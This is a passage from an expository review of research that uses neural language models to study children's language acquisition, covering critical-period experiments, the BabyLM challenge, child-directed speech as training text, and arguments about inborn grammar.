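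Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested the second explanation. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens of each language and six passes over the text. The models' design, training task and total exposure to the second language stayed the same, while the schedule varied:

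| Schedule | Second language | First language |
|---|---|---|
| Both languages from the start | Learned | Learned equally well |
| First language, then only the second | Learned as well or slightly better | Almost completely forgotten |
| First language, then both | Slightly worse in GPT-2, better in RoBERTa | Kept |

Unlike people, the models learned a second language no worse when they started it late, and they forgot the first even after long experience with it. Constantinescu and colleagues found similar results when they extended training to 48 passes per language. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, they varied the first language and included the programming language Java, which helped the model's later English grammar more than most human languages did.

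The researchers then made the weights harder to change once the model had learned its first language. They used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum of [importance × (current weight − old weight)²]

The sum covers all the weights, and "importance" estimates how much the first language depends on each one. Suppose two weights both move by 0.1, and their importance is 100 and 1. The first change adds λ × 1 to the loss and the second adds only λ × 0.01, so the penalty discourages changes to the first weight much more strongly.

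With this penalty, the models kept much of their first language and learned the second less well, as people do. But the researchers had to choose λ, which controlled the trade-off between the two languages. Keeping the first at its original level raised average surprisal in the second by roughly 2.2 bits. The researchers did not compare the models' grammar with that of people who learn a second language late, so the resemblance to human learning is only broad.

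Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that a critical period is not an inevitable result of successful learning. They rightly treat this as only weak evidence that the human critical period is innate, since a brain might lose flexibility through experience even if a transformer doesn't. The models may also have stayed flexible because the researchers started the second language with a new optimizer. The optimizer is the part of the training program that decides how far each weight moves, and resetting it probably made the updates large again.

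In a small follow-up, *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) trained a two-layer GPT-2 on English and then on German or Finnish, with and without the same kind of penalty. The penalty reduced the importance-weighted change in the weights by about 6% but hardly altered how the two layers represented test sentences. This is weak evidence about critical periods, because the model had trained on only 2,490 English sentences for 70 steps, so it had almost no first language to protect. Benymon and colleagues ran each condition once and call their findings preliminary.

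## Does childlike input make the learning childlike, and what would that prove?

Most language models train on far more language than a child hears, and on a different kind. If that is why they learn differently, a model trained on the amount and kind of language a child hears should learn more like a child. Researchers have tested this idea by limiting the amount of text, changing its source and order, and adding images or feedback. So far none of these changes has clearly made the learning childlike. The experiments also bear on whether children need inborn knowledge of grammar.

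### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition, first held in 2023, to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Warstadt and colleagues based these limits on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they only overhear. That is 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which they rounded up to 100 million. Children would hear 10 million words in their first two to five years.

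The organizers provide a collection of text, but entrants may use their own. In the 2025 collection, 29% of the words came from CHILDES, and most of the rest came from children's stories, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues point out that winning models have often trained on less childlike text than this. Speech to children made up about 10% of the training text for GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner. The 2025 entry that did best on language tests in the 10-million-word track trained on no speech to children.

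The first two rounds allowed unlimited passes over the text. In 2024, entries that trained longer did better, which favoured teams with more computing power. Since 2025, a model may process at most ten times its word limit, counting repeats, so a model in the larger track can still process up to a billion words.

Entrants must also submit a checkpoint for every million words up to 10 million, then for every 10 million up to 100 million, and in the larger track for every 100 million up to a billion. Choshen and colleagues require them partly so that researchers can compare the models' learning with children's. The 2026 round kept these rules and added a track for models trained on English, Dutch and Chinese together. The organizers also cleaned the text, because researchers had found racist and sexualized material in a collection meant to resemble what children hear.

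### What the 2025 round found

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report on 32 models. They gave each model one score for language tests such as BLiMP and another for "human-likeness", which covers matters such as how well its surprisals match people's reading times. The table shows the average of the two scores. The baselines are models that the organizers trained for comparison, including versions of GPT-BERT:

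| Track | Best entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | 39.0 | 43.5 |
| 10 million words | 42.3 | 37.4 |
| Feedback from a larger model | 37.6 | 37.3 |
| Text and images | 19.9 | 31.1 |

The most successful entries changed the training task or the network's design. One learned by filling in hidden words, and the words it predicted least accurately were hidden more often.

BLiMP scores rose across checkpoints as the models processed more text. But on a test of past-tense forms for invented verbs, the models made no progress for the first 10 to 50 million words, and then began to match people's choices more closely. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the models may have moved from memorizing or overgeneralizing to real generalization, but they did not test this.

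On another test, the model has to keep track of which objects are in which box. Scores started high, dropped and then rose again, especially in the 100-million-word track. A model that has barely begun to learn English can't follow a story about boxes, so its high early scores probably came from an accidental cue in the answer choices.

The 2025 round also compared models directly with children. The organizers' program used Chang and Bergen's method to estimate when each model learned each word, then correlated these estimates with children's ages of acquisition from Wordbank. The winner for human-likeness in the 10-million-word track did particularly well on this test.

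That result may mean little. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that its own model's score, a correlation of about −0.8, rested on only one to five words. The program had discarded the rest because their fitted curves failed one of its conditions. With two words, a correlation can only be 1 or −1. With three words and random ages, it will be above 0.8 or below −0.8 about two times in five. We would need to know how many words the winner's score was based on before interpreting it.

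### Speech to children as training text

In 2021 Huebner and colleagues reported that BabyBERTa, trained on 5 million words of speech to children, did about as well on simple grammar tests as a much larger model trained on 30 billion words. This suggested that the way adults talk to children might be unusually good material for learning grammar.

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, compared it with other text. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa on five collections of about 29 million words each, one of which consisted of conversations with children that GPT-4 had written. They tested grammar with Zorro. To test word meaning, they correlated the models' judgements of how similar two words are with people's judgements:

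| Training text | GPT-2: grammar | GPT-2: meaning | RoBERTa: grammar | RoBERTa: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| Conversations by GPT-4 | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| Film and TV subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

CHILDES was the worst training text in three of the four columns and wasn't the best in any. Feng and colleagues conclude that children learn efficiently because of how they learn, not because their input is better. However, the artificial conversations don't show what a child could learn from 29 million words, because GPT-4 wrote them using what it had learned from far more text.

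Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) designed a fairer test in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, because Zorro's template sentences may favour one kind of text over another. They trained models on CHILDES or on the same amount of Wikipedia text in English, French and German, with 2 to 4.5 million words per collection. Results on existing tests were mixed. The two English GPT-2 models both scored 61% on BLiMP, but on Zorro the CHILDES model scored 76% and the Wikipedia model 69%. Part of this gap came from Zorro's sentences with questions, and questions make up 40% of the English CHILDES text.

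Their new test covers subject-verb agreement. It uses only words that occur in both collections and includes both frequent and rare ones. The verb stays the same while the subject changes, as in "The farmer next to the guards arrives" and "The farmers next to the guards arrives", and the model passes if it gives "arrives" a higher probability after the right subject. One version draws its words according to their frequencies in CHILDES and the other according to their frequencies in Wikipedia:

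| Language | CHILDES words: CHILDES model | CHILDES words: Wikipedia model | Wikipedia words: CHILDES model | Wikipedia words: Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63% | 72% | 63% | 75% |
| French | 78% | 86% | 67% | 88% |
| German | 73% | 83% | 69% | 82% |

The Wikipedia models did better in every comparison, even on words chosen to suit CHILDES. Padovani and colleagues suggest that repetitive text lets a model memorize, while varied text forces it to generalize. Only 28% of the three-word sequences in the English CHILDES text were distinct, compared with 68% in Wikipedia. But more accurate models showed only a weak and statistically unreliable tendency to depend less on word frequency. A simpler explanation may be that English marks agreement mainly on present-tense verbs with subjects like "she" or "the farmer", and speech to children is full of "I" and "you".

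Speech to children might help with meaning instead. In their 2026 study of verbs, Padovani and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on four collections: speech to children, conversation between adults, Wikipedia, and other writing such as books and periodicals. They also trained models on two altered versions of each collection. In one, they shuffled the words within each sentence, which removes most English grammar but keeps the same words together. In the other, they kept the grammar but replaced many of the words around the main verb. The models had to choose the verb that fitted a sentence.

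The model trained on ordinary speech to children chose correctly 92.9% of the time, and shuffling lowered its accuracy by 13 percentage points. The drop was 1.2 points larger for Wikipedia and 3.2 points larger for the other writing, but about the same for adult conversation. So if some kinds of text make verbs easier to learn without grammar, the advantage seems to come from speech in general rather than speech to children in particular.

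Shuffling word order harmed verb learning more than replacing words did in all four collections. Padovani and colleagues take this as evidence that grammar matters more for learning verbs than the words that appear with them. That conclusion is less certain than the result itself, because shuffling can affect every word in a sentence, while the replacements changed only 10% to 26% of the words. The test sentences were also in normal order, which was very rare in the shuffled training text.

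### Does the order of the input matter?

Adults speak more simply to a two-year-old than to a ten-year-old, so children might benefit from hearing easy language first. Feng and colleagues divided CHILDES into five parts by the child's age and trained GPT-2 on each part ten times before moving to the next. On Zorro, the model scored 75.6% with the youngest children's conversations first, 77.6% with the oldest first and 76.9% in random order. These differences are about the same size as those between runs with different random seeds.

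Sorting CHILDES by the child's age may do little to sort it by difficulty. About 90% of it comes from conversations with children aged two to five, and *Do syntactic categories help* (2025) found that its syntax differs little with the child's age. Training ten times on one part before starting the next may also have made the model forget some of the earlier parts, as a model can forget its first language when trained on a second.

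BabyLM entrants have tried many other orderings, based on sentence length, word frequency and similar measures, mostly without success. According to Charpentier and colleagues, basing the order on the model's current state works better, for example by choosing sentences for which its predictions are still uncertain. The gains did not depend on going from easy to hard.

The order within a conversation may matter a little more. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the utterances in each CHILDES conversation, grammar scores fell by 1 point for GPT-2 and 2.4 points for RoBERTa, and performance on word similarity dropped more. An answer like "all gone" is easier to learn from when the question comes right before it.

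### Conversation and feedback

A child takes part in conversations, whereas a language model ordinarily just predicts text. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by training a model on 10 million words of short CHILDES exchanges, each three turns long. They then trained it further to prefer a child's real reply to a random one, and compared both versions with a BabyLM baseline that had trained on the full mixture of text:

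| Test | Dialogue model | After training on replies | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 56.1% | 55.6% | 72.2% |
| Simpler grammar (Zorro) | 65.5% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the child's real reply | 64.3% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The model got better at what it practised, but its grammar did not improve. The researchers also tried rewarding it for its own replies, using four kinds of reward based on a larger model's replies or judgements. None of the four improved its choice of replies, and learning was uneven. When a larger model marked the replies out of five, the average mark rose by about half a point, then fell after about 3,000 steps. Similarly, according to Choshen and colleagues' summary, no entry in BabyLM's feedback track beat the best models trained on text alone.

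*LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025) argues that feedback is nevertheless a large part of what models lack. Children get feedback constantly, though rarely as explicit correction. Parents show whether something went wrong by asking "What?" or nodding. The paper cites experiments in which adults learning an artificial language mastered a pattern like "gave John the book" and "gave the book to John" only when they got feedback.

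To see how human feedback changes a model, researchers compared two versions of GPT-3 on subject-verb agreement in sentences like "The dog with the cats is". One had been trained only to predict text. The other had also been trained with human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Across sentence types, the text-only version's difficulty did not correlate with people's (−0.04). People had the most trouble when a plural noun followed a singular subject, while this version handled many such sentences well and struggled with relative clauses. The version trained with feedback was closer to people and made some of the same errors.

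This is weak evidence that feedback caused the resemblance. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues say that feedback was "seemingly" the main difference between the two versions, which implies that there may have been others. The prompt also included instructions like those given to the human participants, and a model trained only to predict text is generally worse at following instructions. The timing of the feedback wasn't childlike either, because the model had already learned English before anyone ranked its answers.

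### Images and a child's view

Adding images has not helped small models learn language either. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry with images beat the organizers' baselines that year. The only such entry in 2025 fell well short of the baselines. Takmaz and colleagues, in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* (2025), confirm that models trained with images do worse on tests of language alone. Averaging the weights of these models with those of a text-only model recovered part of the lost performance.

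The images in these experiments are a poor substitute for what a child sees. Half of the words in BabyLM's text-and-image collection come from captions, which describe pictures for strangers, whereas a parent who says "Look, it fell!" leaves the child to work out what fell. Charpentier and colleagues also acknowledge that entrants had to use ready-made numerical representations of the pictures, which may have held the models back.

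Video from a child's own viewpoint would be closer to what a child takes in. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sheybani and colleagues, who trained vision models on recordings from infants. The models performed better when they received the recordings in order of age than in reverse. They learned from images, not language, but the result suggests that changes with age in what children see may help learning more than changes in the grammar they hear.

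### An argument from models to children

Some researchers value small models less as imitations of children than as proofs of what is possible. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model learned a certain grammatical structure.
2. Its input was no richer than a child's.
3. The model had no inborn constraint that favoured this structure.
4. Therefore a learner doesn't need such a constraint to acquire the structure from a child's input.

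The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and a single successful model would be enough. But the conclusion is only that children could learn without the constraint, and they might have it anyway. A failed model proves even less, since another might succeed.

In 2023 Steven Piantadosi went further and claimed that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues are more cautious. They treat large models as idealized learners, free of most human limits on memory and experience, that show how far learning from statistics can go. On this view, models can cast doubt on the claim that grammar can't be learned without inborn rules, even if they don't closely resemble children. But a model trained on trillions of words can show only that grammar is learnable from that much text. Whether a child could learn it that way depends on the second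 premise.

### Was the input no richer than a child's?

Bazin and colleagues cite estimates that put the 100-million-word limit at about twice what a child needs for adult-like syntax. A BabyLM entry may go through that much text ten times. The text also includes encyclopedia articles and other writing with longer and more varied sentences than a toddler hears. This matters because models in Padovani and colleagues' experiments learned agreement better from Wikipedia.

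Transcripts also remove some of the work a child has to do. An infant has to find the words in a stream of sound, whereas a transcript already separates them, spells each one the same way every time and leaves out the noise. In most of these experiments, the tokenizer has also processed the whole collection before the model's first training step.

In other ways the models get less than a child does. They can't see what people are talking about, hear intonation, or make a request and see whether it works. These gaps don't weaken the argument, because learning a structure without such help would be more impressive. Only the models' advantages over children count against the premise, so the most convincing experiment would train a model on a few tens of millions of words of transcribed speech in a single pass.

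### Does the test show that the model has the structure?

On BLiMP, GPT-BERT scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, short of the human standard of about 90% or more. GPT-BERT learned partly by filling in hidden words. Among models that only predict the next word, the best score Bazin and colleagues found was 75%.

The averages also hide poor results on the structures the debate is about. Linguists who argue for inborn constraints rely on rare structures, such as "Which letter did you burn without reading?", where "which letter" is the object of both "burn" and "reading". Models trained on CHILDES did barely better than chance on such sentences. The BabyLM-sized models tested by Yang and colleagues, and by Yedetore and colleagues, did no better at forming questions with a relative clause in the subject.

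Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found more favourable evidence that models from the 2024 BabyLM round had learned a variety of constructions, including hard ones. This matters because a model that reliably mastered just one disputed structure would be enough to refute the case for inborn constraints on that structure. Bazin and colleagues set too high a standard when they conclude that the BabyLM results don't refute the case, since no model reaches a human level consistently across benchmarks. But models of this size have failed on questions, the most studied of the disputed structures.

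High scores wouldn't settle the question either. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, the linguists' reply to Piantadosi, objects that neural networks are notorious for using shortcuts to pass tests. This is a problem for minimal pairs made from templates.

### Did the model start without the constraint?

A network with random weights has learned no grammar, but its design favours some generalizations over others. In their reply, the linguists cite a 2020 experiment in which researchers trained several kinds of network on the same small set of examples. The examples fitted both a hierarchical and a linear rule. Transformers and LSTMs with attention learned the hierarchical rule. LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks, which process short stretches of input at a time, learned the linear one. The linguists also ask why engineers would keep adjusting their designs if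 design made so little difference to what a network can learn.

Competition strengthens this objection, because dozens of teams adjust their models and the models that score best on tests of English win. This selection can build a preference for English-like patterns into a model's design without anyone intending it. BabyLM withholds some of its tests until two weeks before the deadline to discourage teams from fitting their models to them, but BLiMP is public and has been part of every round.

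Large models seem to have preferences that suit human language. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models learned English more easily than artificial languages designed to be unlike any human one. They present this as evidence that models resemble people, but it is also evidence against treating a model as a blank slate.

The linguists argue that if models ever learn grammar from small amounts of text, it will be because researchers have given them the right biases, and they suggest that those biases would be a form of universal grammar, the inborn knowledge that Chomsky proposed. That depends on whether the biases are specific to language. The argument seems fair for a network given tree diagrams of sentences, but it is less convincing for one given a stack or a short memory, which might help with music or planning as much as with relative clauses. If every useful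 bias counted as universal grammar, no successful learner could be evidence against it, and the theory would no longer make a claim about language in particular.

### How much does a matching curve prove?

A model can acquire words or structures in the same order as children without learning by the same method, so learning curves aren't necessarily stronger evidence than test scores. Two quite different learners can follow the same order if both find rare or long sentences hard. A matching order is better evidence of a shared method when different methods would be unlikely to produce it.

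Suppose that before an experiment we think it equally likely that a model and a child learn some structures in the same way or in different ways. If they learn in the same way, the orders will match 90% of the time:

| If they learn in different ways, the orders match | Chance of "the same way" after a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time, because both orders follow frequency | 60% | 20% |
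| 5% of the time, because the order is unusual | 95% | 10% |

When frequency and difficulty already predict the order in which children learn, finding the same order in a model barely changes our view, though finding a different order changes it much more. The three grammatical stages in Evanson and colleagues' study are close to this case, since simple sentences are both more common and easier than relative clauses. A match is more persuasive when frequency and difficulty predict a different order, or when the model also makes the particular mistakes children make.

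Mismatches also have a weakness, because they don't show what caused them. The model may differ from the child in its learning method, its input, its task or the way researchers measured it. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one of these at a time. For instance, when models trained on speech to children also failed to learn concrete words early, the bookish style of other models' training text became a less likely explanation.

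In the experiments on input, replacing speech to children with other text makes no consistent difference to models' grammar scores. Bazin and colleagues conclude that models and children must learn in different ways. If models worked as children do, they argue, bringing the input closer to a child's should have an effect.

That would follow only if children depended on this kind of input, and the evidence is divided. In English-speaking families, speech addressed to children seems to help them more than speech they overhear. Yet Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech directed at them and still learn their language. A 2024 review that Padovani and colleagues cite found good evidence for the benefits of child-directed speech only in narrow areas, such as learning the melody of speech. A model that learns grammar equally well without child-directed speech might resemble children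 in this respect.

Bazin and colleagues answer that at least the share of speech in the training text should matter, because nearly all the language young children get is speech. It mattered slightly in the study of verb meaning, where models trained on conversation handled scrambled word order better than models trained on writing.
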